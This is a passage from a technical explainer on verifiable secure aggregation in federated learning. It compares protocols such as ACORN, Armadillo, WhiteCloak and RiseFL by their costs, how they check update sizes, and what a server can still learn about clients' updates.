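Bell and colleagues therefore make each client commit to its seeds before it knows who its neighbours will be. As Ma and colleagues describe the protocol, two neighbours each contribute a seed, and they generate their common mask from the sum. Each client gives the server a commitment to its seed. It also splits the seed into secret shares and provides the numbers that Feldman's scheme uses to verify them. The server disqualifies a client if the shares don't match the committed seed.

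Excluding one cheating client can expose another. Once client 3 is excluded, the server can expand the restored seed and compare the result with client 2's commitment to 31. It then has to exclude client 2 as well and restore the masks that client 2 shares with its other neighbours. Bell and colleagues repeat the exclusion for a number of rounds that grows with $\log n$.

Ma and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 clients, the whole protocol has at least a 90% chance of finishing within 9 rounds of communication if 1% of clients are corrupt, 11 rounds if 5% are, and 13 rounds if 10% are.

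The guarantee also holds only if the total number of cheaters and dropouts stays within a limit. If the designer allows for losing 10% of 1,000 clients and reserves half of that allowance for cheaters, the server gets a valid sum as long as fewer than 50 clients cheat and no more than 50 others drop out.

Removing clients can add a lot of communication. For 1,000 clients and updates of about 262,000 entries, Bell and colleagues put each client's messages at 1.03 megabytes in ACORN-detect and 1.35 megabytes in ACORN-robust if up to 5% of clients are corrupt and up to 5% drop out. If both limits are 33%, the messages take 1.06 megabytes in ACORN-detect and 14 megabytes in ACORN-robust.

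To remove a client that fails the check, the server collects the client's self-mask and pairwise masks, which together let the server read the client's update. A malicious server could falsely accuse an honest client and read its update in the same way. Bell and colleagues therefore claim privacy only against a semi-honest server. Ma and colleagues suggest making the server attach evidence to each accusation, which would require more communication.

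Bell and colleagues did not implement ACORN-robust, but the full version of their paper, last revised in August 2023, contains the algorithm.

### Armadillo

Armadillo, which Ma and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, has no pairwise masks to leave behind. Its masking resembles the short-key variant described earlier, except that each client uses a key of its own, $s_i$, and the large number multiplies the update $x_i$ instead of the noise $e_i$:

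$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i \pmod q$$

The matrix $A$ and the large number $\Delta$ are public. The server adds the messages in an outer layer, and a committee helps it add the short keys in an inner layer. The server then subtracts $A$ times the sum of the keys, rounds each entry to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$, and divides by $\Delta$.

In an example with $q = 10{,}007$, $A = 1{,}234$ and $\Delta = 100$, client 1 has update 4, key 3 and noise 2, so it sends 3,702 + 2 + 400 = 4,104. Client 2 has update 7, key 5 and noise −1, so it sends 6,170 − 1 + 700 = 6,869. The messages add up to 10,973. Subtracting 8 × 1,234 leaves 1,101, which rounds to 1,100 and gives the correct sum, 11. To remove client 2, the server leaves out client 2's message and the committee leaves out client 2's key. The server then computes 4,104 − 3,702 = 402, which gives 4, without having to correct client 1's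 message.

The three rounds of communication work as follows:

1. Every selected client sends the server its masked update, commitments and proofs. It also splits its key into one encrypted share for each committee member and commits to every share.
2. The server discards clients with bad proofs and forwards the remaining shares. Each committee member decrypts its shares and compares them with the commitments. If a share is wrong, it sends a complaint.
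3. The server checks the complaints and announces the final list of clients. Each member adds up its shares for exactly these clients and sends the total. The server corrects false totals from malicious members and restores the sum of the keys.

The complaints are necessary because a malicious client could send a correct share to one member and a false share to another. If each member skipped the false shares it received, the members would add up shares from different sets of clients, and combining their totals wouldn't give a correct sum.

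Malicious members could also complain about honest clients. A complaining member must therefore reveal the key to only the encrypted share in dispute and prove that the key is correct, so that the server can decrypt the share and compare it with the commitment. But a malicious client could copy an honest client's encrypted share, submit it as its own, and read it once a member's complaint reveals the key. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues tie every encrypted share to a particular aggregation, sender and recipient. Members can then reject a copied share as invalid without decrypting it.

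The size of the committee determines how many corrupt or missing members the protocol tolerates. Let $C$ be the number of members, $c$ the number of corrupt ones and $u$ the number that drop out. Each client hides all $\lambda$ numbers of its key in a single polynomial of degree $d$, so every member receives only one share. The polynomial must satisfy

$$c + \lambda - 1 < d < C - u - 2c$$

The left side keeps the corrupt members from learning anything about the key, and the right side leaves enough correct shares to recover the sum of the keys. Corrupt members count twice because the server has to both locate their errors and recover the sum without their answers.

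With the published values, $C = 512$, $\lambda = 256$ and $d = 331$, the committee tolerates up to 75 corrupt members, and $u + 2c$ can be at most 180. For example, if 75 members are corrupt, up to 30 others can drop out. If at most 5% of all clients are corrupt and at most 5% drop out, a randomly selected committee breaks these limits with probability $2^{-52}$. An operator who expects more corrupt clients needs a larger committee.

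Ordinary clients can leave after sending their first message. As in ACORN-robust, privacy requires a semi-honest server. A malicious server could forward an honest client's share with the wrong commitment, causing an honest committee member to reveal the share in a complaint. Committee members keep their decryption keys for many rounds, so an attacker who breaks into their devices later could decrypt old shares that the server has stored. The operator should replace these keys regularly and have members erase the old ones.

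Ma and colleagues tested updates with up to about 16,000 entries, fewer than the 44,426 weights of the small digit network discussed earlier. They consider large language models out of scope.

### Barring repeat offenders

Removing a client from one round doesn't prevent it from cheating in the next. A server that knows the client's identity can stop selecting it. But some systems let clients take part under anonymous credentials that change every round to prevent tracking, and a barred client could return under a new credential.

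Lu, Cui and Lu, in *WhiteCloak* (2026), extend ACORN to bar such clients without revealing who they are. An issuer first registers every client under a permanent ID, which also prevents an attacker from creating unlimited fake clients. In each round, the client combines its ID with a new random number to derive a fresh credential. It must then prove three statements in zero knowledge:

1. The issuer has registered its ID.
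2. The new credential comes from this ID.
3. The ID is not behind any credential on the blacklist.

Another proof shows that all three statements are about the same hidden ID, so a barred client can't use another ID that isn't barred to prove the third statement. Suppose the server blacklists the credential that a client used in round 5. In round 6, the client has a different credential but the same ID, so it can't prove the third statement.

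WhiteCloak's blacklist has several levels because a software fault might cause an honest client to fail a check. Each offence moves the client up one level, and the server bars it only at level $q$. Suppose an honest client's proof fails by accident once in every 1,000 rounds on average. Over 1,000 rounds, the client has a 63% chance of at least one failure, an 8% chance of at least three and a 0.4% chance of at least five. A higher $q$ therefore protects honest clients but gives attackers more attempts, although the server still removes their updates each time. The system lifts bans automatically after a set time, and a client can appeal by proving its innocence.

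Lu and colleagues present WhiteCloak as the first of these systems to identify a client that uses a false mask. Their comparison table lists ACORN-robust as unable to do this, although Bell and colleagues designed it to do so. The running times in the same column match Bell and colleagues' measurements for ACORN-detect, so the comparison probably describes ACORN-detect.

WhiteCloak assumes a semi-honest server, because a malicious one could blacklist honest clients. It also uses Groth16 proofs, which need a trusted setup. It can bar only clients that fail a check, so an attacker who builds up a backdoor through updates within the size limit is never blacklisted.

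### Starting the next round before verification

Verifying hundreds of proofs can delay training. Under optimistic continuation, the server adds the updates, sends out the new model and verifies the proofs while clients train on it. If a proof fails, the server discards every model derived from the affected sum and restarts from the last verified model.

The server has to discard the whole round, because it knows only the sum of the updates and can't subtract the bad one. It could try to compute a second sum without the client, but the difference between the two sums would be exactly that client's update. An honest client with faulty software would then lose its privacy.

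Let $a$ be the duration of a round without verification and $v$ the time needed to verify the proofs, with $v$ no longer than $a$. If the server waits and leaves out clients with bad proofs, each round takes $a + v$. If it continues optimistically, a good round takes $a$, but a bad one wastes $a + v$. With a share $p$ of bad rounds, optimistic continuation is faster on average if

$$p < \frac{v}{a + 2v}$$

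With 60-second rounds and 20 seconds of verification, the threshold is 20%. A malicious client could force a rollback in every round by sending a bad proof each time, so the server must be able to bar it. The server can easily do this for norm proofs because it can trace them to their senders.

The server should run the mask check in ACORN-detect without delay, because the check needs answers from clients that may soon go offline and takes the server very little work. The operator should not deploy unverified models, which might contain a backdoor, and should store the last verified model until verification catches up. Armadillo's server can avoid rollbacks by verifying early proofs while it waits for slower clients' first messages.

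### The order of the server's actions

The server should deal with dropouts first, then bad proofs, then inconsistent masks.

1. For a dropout, the server leaves the client off the list once the deadline has passed, and ignores any late message. With pairwise masks, it restores the missing client's mask key and removes the leftover masks. In Armadillo, it has nothing to repair. If too few clients remain, it ends the round.
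2. For a bad norm proof, the server removes the client before announcing the list and treats it as a dropout. It records the failure against the client's identity or anonymous credential. If it has already added the update, it rolls back to the last verified model.
3. For an inconsistent mask, the response depends on the protocol. In RoFL and ACORN-detect, the server discards the sum and starts again with different clients. In ACORN-robust, it compares the neighbours' commitments, excludes the cheater and repeats the check. In Armadillo, a false mask leads to a bad proof, and a false key share leads to a bad proof or a valid complaint, so the server excludes the client before the committee adds up the keys.

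## Estimating the cost and reducing it

With a single server, producing the client's proof usually takes most of the computing time in a size check. On a laptop, ACORN-detect takes about 0.29 milliseconds per model parameter, or nearly five minutes for a model with a million parameters. A phone takes about 15 minutes for the same model. Each way of reducing this time weakens the limit on update size, enlarges the messages or lowers the model's accuracy.

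### What the check adds to a training round

Bell and colleagues trained four models on a quad-core laptop, with and without ACORN-detect. They give bandwidth for the whole training run, so the uploads below are their totals divided by the number of rounds.

| Model | Parameters | Training only | Round without check | Round with L2 check | Upload without and with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
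| Digits | 19,000 | 1.17 s | 1.19 s | 6.65 s | 34 and 36 KB |
| Photos, small | 62,000 | 0.83 s | 0.86 s | 18.8 s | 110 and 112 KB |
| Photos, large | 273,000 | 20.8 s | 20.9 s | 100 s | 485 and 487 KB |
| Text | 818,000 | 284 s | 285 s | 520 s | 1,454 and 1,457 KB |

The check adds 0.29 milliseconds per parameter for all four models, so the added time is easy to predict. The relative slowdown depends on how long training takes. The check makes a round more than 20 times as long for the small photo network, which trains in under a second, but less than twice as long for the text model, which trains for almost five minutes. The upload grows by at most 5%.

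Enforcing only an L∞ limit would save at most 4% of the round time, because the L2 proof already includes a range proof for every entry.

On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, the same computations took three times as long on average as on a laptop. For 8,192 entries of 16 bits, generating the proof took 8.2 seconds on the phone and 2.3 seconds on the laptop, a factor of 3.6.

### Four systems on the same machine

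*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison. It introduces RiseFL, a single-server system that checks random projections of the update, and compares it with three other systems on a computer with an Intel i7-8550U processor and 16 GB of memory. The table shows the results for 100,000 parameters and 100 clients, up to 10 of them malicious.

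| System | Client time | Server time, all clients | Communication per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12.5 GB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 37 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

With a million parameters, only RiseFL finished. The other three ran out of memory.

The client times in the table give a plausible ranking, but the absolute values are high. By Bell and colleagues' measurements, an ACORN client would need about 28 seconds for 100,000 parameters, roughly a ninth of the time in the table. RoFL's designers also measured client times about an eighth as long as those in the table. Since both systems slowed down by a similar factor, the cause is probably the machine or the cryptographic library. RiseFL might also run faster on better hardware, so its 28-fold advantage over ACORN on the client may be real.

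The table's server time for ACORN is misleading. It is 51 seconds per client, but Bell and colleagues' ACORN server took about 0.11 seconds per client for vectors of the same length. A slower machine can't explain a factor of more than 400. The comparison probably left out batch verification, which Bell and colleagues' server uses. Because the proofs share the same public group elements, the server can combine the exponents with random weights and process each element once instead of once per client. With batching, ACORN's server would be at least as fast as RiseFL's.

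The figures for the size of EIFFeL's messages also conflict. For 10,000 parameters and 100 clients, Zhu and colleagues give 1,250 MB per client, while Bell and colleagues quote 94 MB from EIFFeL's designers. The higher figure probably includes a share of every bit of every entry, because its formula includes the number of bits. Even 94 MB is too much for most phones.

### Figures from each system's designers

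The next table lists measurements that the designers made on their own machines. The rows are not comparable because the lengths, number formats and hardware differ.

| System | Entries | Clients | Hardware | Client time | Server time per client | Upload | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, L2 | 262,000 | measured per client | cloud machine, 16 virtual cores | 157 s | 19–20 s | 75 MB | 6 |
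| ACORN-detect | 262,144 | 500 | laptop, one thread | 76 s | 0.29 s | 0.84 MB | 7 |
| Armadillo | about 16,000 | up to 2,000 | Apple M4 | 15 s | 0.015 s | 0.66 MB | 3 |
| RiseFL | 1,000,000 | 100 | Intel i7-8550U | 79 s | 13 s | 31 MB | 3 |

For RiseFL, the last column counts stages, one of which has two steps. EIFFeL needs four rounds by Ma and colleagues' count.

Armadillo's client runs on one thread and its server runs on eight. For an update of the same length, an ACORN-detect client uploads 54 KB. Armadillo's client uploads more because it sends a separate 32-byte number for every entry. Each entry in Armadillo's test was an integer from −6 to 6, so it had only 13 possible values, compared with 65,536 in ACORN's test.

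WhiteCloak bars repeat offenders without identifying them. In a test with 500 clients and 25 barred ones, Lu and colleagues found that it added 1.4 seconds per round to ACORN for the digit model and 1.8 seconds for the text model. It also added 36 KB of messages, which is about 2.4% of ACORN's bandwidth for the text model. Lu and colleagues report 0.1% because they mistakenly used ACORN's total for the whole training run as the total for a single round. For the digit model, WhiteCloak doubles the upload. These figures exclude the proof that identifies a client with a false mask, which contains two vectors as long as the update.

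The two-server systems don't fit into the table. A PINE client sends a single message to each server, and for a million entries the proof adds less than 1% to the upload. The PINE variant that lowers overhead by leaking a little about the update loses this advantage at ten million entries, because it then needs 9-byte instead of 8-byte numbers. Its overhead rises to 12.6%, compared with 0.13% for standard PINE. Rothblum and colleagues compare PINE with ELSA only in general terms. An ELSA client sends more than one additional number per entry, although it can send most of this data before it finishes training. ELSA therefore suits clients that have time to prepare, and PINE suits those that connect only once.

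### How communication rounds add waiting time

A server that waits for slow clients can spend longer waiting than computing. Ma and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 clients and a protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts across all rounds. With three rounds, the protocol can lose 3.3% of clients per round, and the server has to wait 12 seconds each time. With nine rounds, it can lose only 1.1% per round, so the server has to wait 22.5 seconds each time. Tripling the number of rounds therefore increases the total wait nearly sixfold, from 36 to 203 seconds.

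Including computation, Armadillo took 37–55 seconds. ACORN-robust would take at least 203–341 seconds, an estimate based on a count of its operations. At the lengths that Ma and colleagues tested, waiting takes longer than computing.

Armadillo's time advantage shrinks as updates get longer. At 16,000 entries, an Armadillo client computes for about 5.6 seconds longer than an ACORN-robust client. If this difference grows in proportion to the update's length, then at around half a million entries it cancels out the 167 seconds Armadillo saves by using fewer rounds. For larger models, a faster proof saves more time than fewer rounds do.

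### A budget for a phone model

The table below covers a phone model with one million parameters and 500 clients per round. Entries marked (e) are extrapolations. They assume that costs grow in proportion to length and, when the starting figure is for a laptop, that a phone takes three times as long.

| System | Client time | Upload | Server time for 500 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN-detect | 14 min (e) | 3.4 MB | 9 min (e) |
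| RiseFL | 4 min (e) | 31 MB | 68 min (e) |
| Armadillo | at least 15 min (e) | 32 MB (e) | 8 min on eight threads (e) |
| RoFL, L2 | 33 min (e) | 286 MB (e) | 10 hours (e) |

RoFL's client time comes from a cloud machine with two virtual cores, meant to represent weak devices. Armadillo's is for an Apple M4, a desktop and laptop chip, and for updates far longer than those for which its designers chose the security parameters.

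The server can shorten verification by dividing the proofs into small batches and verifying them on many machines. With 16 processor cores, ACORN's nine minutes would fall to about 35 seconds. Smaller batches should also need less memory, which matters for long updates. In the ACORN test, verifying 500 proofs for updates of 524,288 entries or more exhausted the laptop's 16 GB of memory, so there are no measurements for those lengths.

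The client time is harder to reduce because the round lasts until the slowest phone the server waits for has finished. If the phone is charging overnight, 14 minutes may be acceptable. If the phone trains for 30 seconds between other tasks, many users will pick it up before the proof is finished, and the dropout rate will rise. RiseFL saves about ten minutes of computation but adds 28 MB to the upload, which takes 22 seconds at 10 megabits per second. RiseFL is therefore faster overall, but it may be a poor choice for users with a small data allowance.

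An operator with two independent servers can avoid most of this work by using PINE, whose clients use ordinary modular arithmetic instead of elliptic-curve operations. The upload is about 8 MB.

### Large models and small adapters

Full updates to a language model with seven billion weights are too large for these single-server systems. At the rates measured for a million entries, an ACORN-detect client would compute for 23 days on a laptop and upload 23 GB, while a RiseFL client would compute for six days and upload 216 GB. A PINE client would upload 56 GB, four times the size of the plain update at 16 bits per weight. These figures are extrapolated by a factor of 7,000, and memory would run out much earlier. Recent tests use far smaller models, and the largest in WhiteCloak (2026) had 818,000 parameters.

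However, clients rarely need to train all the weights. A low-rank adapter leaves the model unchanged and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which have 65,536 entries in total instead of 16.8 million. For a model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices of this size per layer, the adapter has about 4.2 million parameters.

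If we extrapolate from a million entries, an ACORN-detect client would need 20 minutes on a laptop and upload 14 MB. A RiseFL client would need five and a half minutes and upload 130 MB. Both are realistic for hospitals or banks that train for an hour per round. Reducing the narrow side from 8 to 1 would divide these times and upload sizes by eight.

A limit on the adapter's update does not directly limit the change to the model's weights. Suppose that a weight's correction is the product of two factors, currently 10 and 0. Raising the second factor by 0.1 changes the weight by 1. If the factors $P$ and $Q$ change by $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$, the correction changes by

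$$P\,\Delta Q + \Delta P\,Q + \Delta P\,\Delta Q$$

The same update therefore has a larger effect when the existing factors are large. An operator should calculate the limit from the current factors, or keep one factor fixed so that the effect depends only on the other.

### Checking a random subset of entries

For an L∞ limit, the server can save time by having each client prove the range of only some entries. Each client commits to its whole update before the server chooses the entries at random, so the client can't change its update after learning which entries the server will check.

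If $v$ of the $\ell$ entries are oversized and the server checks $c$ of them, the probability of missing every oversized entry is

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \frac{\binom{\ell - v}{c}}{\binom{\ell}{c}} \approx \left(1-\frac{c}{\ell}\right)^{v}$$

Suppose the update has 100,000 entries and the server checks 1% of them. The probability that it misses every oversized entry is about 0.004% if 1% of the entries are oversized and 99% if only one is.

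RoFL offers this method as an option. It assumes that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the entries, and it accepts a miss probability of $10^{-8}$. By the formula, the server then has to check about 3,700 entries, however long the update is. For 262,000 parameters, checking only a sample reduced the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's from 19 to 3 seconds per client. The upload size stayed the same because clients still had to commit to every entry.

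The saving is large, but the assumption behind it is weak. RoFL argues that an attack through very few entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues consider a few large entries enough to corrupt a model, so they find zPROBE's subset check, described earlier, insufficient. In the earlier example of a corner pixel that is always black, a single weight is enough to plant a backdoor. Such a weight may be harder to find in a deep network, but nobody has shown that finding one is impossible, and an attacker can search offline.

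Checking a subset of entries can guarantee that most entries are within the limit, but not that all of them are. The check catches known attacks that spread their changes across the model. It is unsuitable when the server must enforce the limit against an attacker who knows how the check works. It can't enforce an L2 limit at all, because a single huge entry that the server skips can cause wraparound.

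### Checking random projections

RiseFL avoids this weakness by checking random combinations of all the entries. A projection of the update $u$ is the sum of its entries multiplied by random weights:

$$\langle a, u\rangle = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_\ell u_\ell$$

A large entry affects almost every projection, so an attacker can't hide it among entries that the server skips.

The squared projections estimate the squared norm. Suppose that the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Squaring the sum gives a term $a_ja_k\,u_ju_k$ for every pair of entries. For two different entries, the average of $a_ja_k$ is zero. For an entry paired with itself, the average of $a_j^2$ is one. Therefore

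$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle a,u\rangle^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} u_j^2 = \lVert u\rVert_2^2$$

For the update (3, −2), the weights (1, 1) give a projection of 1 and the weights (1, −1) give 5. The squares, 1 and 25, average 13, which equals the squared norm of the update.

RiseFL draws its weights from a normal distribution, because the exact spread of the result is then known. With $k$ projections, the sum of their squares divided by $\lVert u\rVert_2^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $k$ and variance $2k$. The server accepts the update if

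$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\langle a_t,u\rangle^2 \le B^2\gamma$$

The designers choose $\gamma$ so that an honest update of norm $B$ fails with a probability of only $2^{-128}$.

The protocol applies this test to a hidden update as follows:

1. The client draws a random number $r$ and commits to each entry as $C_j = g^{u_j}w_j^{\,r}$, where $g$ and the $w_j$ are public group members. It also splits $r$ into secret shares for the other clients.
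2. The server draws the random weights. For each projection $t$, it publishes the product $h_t$ of the $w_j$, each raised to the power $a_{tj}$. Clients verify these products in a batch, since a malicious server might send false ones.
3. Raising each $C_j$ to the power $a_{tj}$ and multiplying the results gives $g^{\langle a_t,u\rangle}h_t^{\,r}$, a commitment to the projection. The client proves that each projection is small enough not to wrap around when squared, and that the sum of the squares is within the bound.
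4. The server removes clients whose proofs fail. The others add up their shares of the remaining clients' random numbers. The server restores the total, removes it from the product of the commitments, and reads the sum of the updates.

RiseFL, by Zhu and colleagues, uses 1,000 projections, so the computationally intensive range proofs cover about 1,000 numbers instead of a million. The gain is small for a model with only 1,000 parameters, where the client takes 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for ACORN. RiseFL can also finish a round despite malicious clients, if they are a minority.

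### The tolerance of random projections

The test almost never rejects an honest update, so it has to accept some oversized ones. For 1,000 projections, $\gamma$ is about 1,702, while the expected sum for an update of norm $B$ is $1{,}000B^2$. An update therefore has about an even chance of passing if its norm is $\sqrt{1.702}\,B$, or $1.3B$. The chances for other norms follow from the chi-squared distribution:

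| Norm of the update | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| $1.2B$ | over 99.9% |
| $1.3B$ | 57% |
| $1.4B$ | 0.1% |
| $1.5B$ | about one in a billion |

An attacker who wants to pass reliably can exceed the limit by about 20%, which raises the cap on malicious influence from $mB/n$ to $1.2\,mB/n$. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in choosing $B$. An operator who needs a firm cap can divide the intended limit by 1.5, but honest clients then have to clip more of their updates.

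The tolerance depends on the number of projections. With 100 projections, an update with a norm of about $2B$ has an even chance of passing. With 10,000, that norm falls to $1.09B$, but the client has 100 times as many projections to prove. Allowing more false rejections also lowers it. If one in a million honest updates at the limit may fail, the norm is about $1.11B$ with 1,000 projections. Clients that clip to slightly below the limit would fail even less often.

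RiseFL's other drawback is its large messages. Each entry needs its own 32-byte commitment, as in RoFL, so the upload for a million parameters is about nine times ACORN's. RiseFL also doesn't suit an operator who needs an exact L∞ limit, because a projection combines all the entries and can't show whether each one is in range. Zhu and colleagues describe an extension for L∞ limits, but it proves only an approximate bound.

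### Training fewer parameters

All these costs fall if clients send a shorter vector. In random subspace learning, the server fixes a random matrix $P$ with $\ell$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is much smaller than $\ell$. Clients train only a vector $z$ of length $d$, and the model's weights are

$$w = w_0 + Pz$$

where $w_0$ stands for the initial weights. The columns of $P$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. For a change $\Delta z$,

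$$\lVert P\,\Delta z\rVert_2^2 = \Delta z^{\top}P^{\top}P\,\Delta z = \lVert\Delta z\rVert_2^2$$

An L2 limit on the short update is therefore an equally tight limit on the change to the full model. This doesn't apply to an L∞ limit, because $P$ mixes the entries.

RoFL's designers tested the method with an L2 limit and 48 clients on cloud machines.

| Model | Parameters before and after | Round time before and after | Accuracy before and after |
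|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 and 5,000 | 131 s and 26 s | 99% and 97% |
| Photos, small | 62,000 and 12,000 | 280 s and 53 s | 60% and 58% |
| Photos, large | 273,000 and 40,000 | 2,250 s (e) and 208 s | 85% and 82% |

Unlike random projections, subspace training keeps the limit exact. It also shortens both the proof and the upload, but accuracy falls by two to three percentage points. For the digit model, this raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. The operator also has to find a suitable $d$ for each task by trial and error.

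Storing $P$ can also become a problem. For the large photo network, it would have nearly 11 billion entries, so clients need a matrix with a regular structure that they can generate from a seed as they go.

Using a subspace also works with the faster systems. Reducing the number of parameters from 273,000 to 40,000 would cut ACORN-detect's check on a laptop from 79 seconds to about 12, by extrapolation. An operator who trains a small adapter already has most of this saving and may not need a subspace as well.

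If the server's work is the bottleneck, the optimistic continuation described earlier can help. In RoFL's tests, it sped up training by 39% for the large image model and by 18% for the text model. It doesn't shorten the client's proof, so it helps little if the phones are the slowest part.

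## Judging what the server can still learn

A hidden size check should reveal to the server only whether an update is within the limit. Cryptographers define this requirement precisely by comparing the protocol with an imaginary trusted party. The comparison covers the protocol's messages, but not what the sum reveals or what happens when the server sends out a maliciously altered model. Most of the recent attacks exploit one of these two gaps.

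### The comparison with a trusted party

Suppose all clients give their updates to someone they trust completely. This person tests each update against the size limit, adds up those that pass, and gives the server the sum and the result of each test. A protocol is private if the server, and any clients working with it, learn no more from the protocol's messages than they would from that sum and those results.

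To prove this, cryptographers write a simulator, a program that receives only the trusted party's answer and fabricates the messages the server would see. In the earlier example with three clients, the updates were 4, 7 and 2. With the pairwise masks alone, the clients send 89, 58 and 66, which add up to 13 modulo 100. Given only this total, a simulator can draw 21 and 70 at random, then choose 22 to make the sum 13 again. Every triple with this total is equally likely whether the messages are real or simulated, so the real messages contain no information about the updates beyond their sum.

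With pseudorandom masks and zero-knowledge proofs, the match is no longer perfect, but no efficient program may be able to tell the difference. Zhu and colleagues write the condition as

$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{Real}=1]-\Pr[\text{Ideal}=1]\bigr| \le \text{negl}(\kappa)$$

The first probability is that a distinguishing program outputs 1 when given the real messages, and the second is that it outputs 1 when given the simulated ones. The right-hand side shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/\kappa$ as the security parameter $\kappa$ grows.

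In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker that used one client's message to guess which images the client had trained on. Up to 70% of the images the attacker picked were correct when the message was unprotected, compared with about 50%, no better than chance, when it was masked.

Definitions differ in what the trusted party reveals, so that part is worth reading first when judging a protocol. In Ma and colleagues' definition, the trusted party ends the round without revealing a sum if too many clients are missing. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give their simulator the sum of the honest clients' updates instead of the full sum, because malicious clients know their own updates and can subtract them.

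### What stays visible

In most deployments, the server learns more than the sum. It knows which clients it selected, when their messages arrived, and which clients dropped out or failed the check. If the average is weighted, it may also know how many examples each client has. Anonymous credentials can hide a client's identity from the protocol, but the client's network address may still reveal it.

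The result of the check reveals almost nothing about an honest client's update, because the client knows the limit $B$ in advance and clips its update, so it always passes. An honest client can fail only if it didn't clip, for instance because of a software fault, and the server then learns that the update was larger than $B$.

The server can learn more if it can test one unchanged update against many limits. Suppose a client's update has a norm of 2.3 and the server knows only that the norm is below 8. It tests whether the norm is below 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 in turn, and the answers are yes, no, yes, yes and no, so the norm must lie between 2.25 and 2.5. Each test halves the range, so after $k$ tests its width is $8/2^k$, and ten tests find the norm to within 0.008. A more flexible test could reveal far more than the norm. If the server could ask whether a particular 16-bit entry exceeds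 a threshold of its choice, it could read that entry with only 16 questions.

A protocol should therefore fix one limit before clients submit anything and allow one test per update. When each client proves its own norm, the server can't run a second test without the client's help. The client's software should not produce a second proof for the same update, and it should include the limit in the hash that determines the proof's challenges. In ELSA, the servers compute the norm themselves, so the honest server must not take part in any further comparison.

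Clients that report their norms to help set a median-based limit reveal the number that this precaution protects. Lycklama and colleagues consider this acceptable, and for an honestly run system it often is, since the server can learn little about a million weights from one number. But norms depend on how much data a client has and how badly the current model fits it, so a client that reports in hundreds of rounds reveals how both change over time. A malicious server could also send a model that produces a zero update unless the client's data contain a certain record, then use the reported norm to tell whether the client has that record.

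Operators can avoid collecting individual reports of update norms by having each client add one entry to its update, set to 1 if the update's norm is below a public threshold and 0 otherwise. Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of these entries, which is the number of clients below the threshold. If that is more than half the clients, the server lowers the threshold for the next round. Otherwise it raises it, so the threshold gradually approaches the median norm. Each client has to prove that its added entry is 0 or 1, which takes one more small range proof.

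### When the sum exposes one client

If all the other clients collude with the server, they can subtract their updates from the sum to find the remaining one. If the sum is 13 and the colluders sent 7 and 2, the third client must have sent 4. No protocol can prevent this, because the sum would reveal the same thing even if a trusted party computed it. The number of honest clients in a round therefore matters more than the total number. In a federation of two hospitals with equal shares, each can work out the other's update from the change in the shared model, even if the server is honest.

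According to Bell and colleagues, acceptable accuracy and privacy require a minimum group size of between 100 and 10,000 clients, depending on the application. Most hospital consortia are far smaller. A large group helps only if its clients are real, so the server's operator must not be able to fill it with fake ones.

A server can also isolate an update by comparing two sums. If three clients' updates are 4, 7 and 2, their sum is 13. The first two sum to 11, so the difference, 2, is the third client's update. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) call this the trivial attack in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*. The result is exact only if the other clients send the same updates both times, as they might when a server retries a failed round. If they train again, the difference also includes the changes in their updates.

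The sums don't even have to differ by just one client. Suppose that the server learns the sums for three pairs of clients: 11 for clients 1 and 2, 6 for clients 1 and 3, and 9 for clients 2 and 3. Then client 1's update is

$$\frac{11+6-9}{2}=4$$

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an attack that works even if the server doesn't know which clients took part in which round. The attack uses summary statistics on how often each client participated to reconstruct the participation table, for up to thousands of clients, and then reconstructs the individual updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) point out in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that the server has to send the same model in every round, and clients have to train on the same data each time. The attack also fails in large phone networks, where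 most clients take part only once.

Keeping the same members in every round prevents such comparisons. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which a malicious member might discover that one of the companies had trained on a particular compound. It argues that the member can't tell which one, as long as all of them take part in every round. A small federation should therefore cancel a round when a member is missing, if the delay is acceptable.

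Yu and colleagues study learning without a central server, where each participant receives the sum of its neighbours' models. Because neighbourhoods overlap, colluding participants can follow the protocol and still collect many different sums of the same hidden models. They don't know how much weight each model has in these sums, but by pooling them they can recover both the weights and the models with lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a grid of points. The attack doesn't apply to a single server that includes each update in only one sum, but it might apply to one that releases sums for overlapping groups, such as regions and age groups.

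### Private data in an honest sum

Even a sum over many honest clients can reveal training data. If every client takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$ and all have equal shares, the change in the model gives the average gradient:

$$\bar g = \frac{w-w'}{\eta}$$

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes that the server can compute this without seeing any individual update. The result is the gradient the server would get if all the clients' examples were in one large batch. Four clients with 32 images each are then no better protected than one client with 128. The peeling attack described at the beginning recovered nearly all the images in batches of that size. For the vulnerable type of network, secure aggregation over four clients would therefore hide who owned the images but not the images themselves. The formula does not hold exactly when clients take many steps or use an optimiser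 such as Adam.

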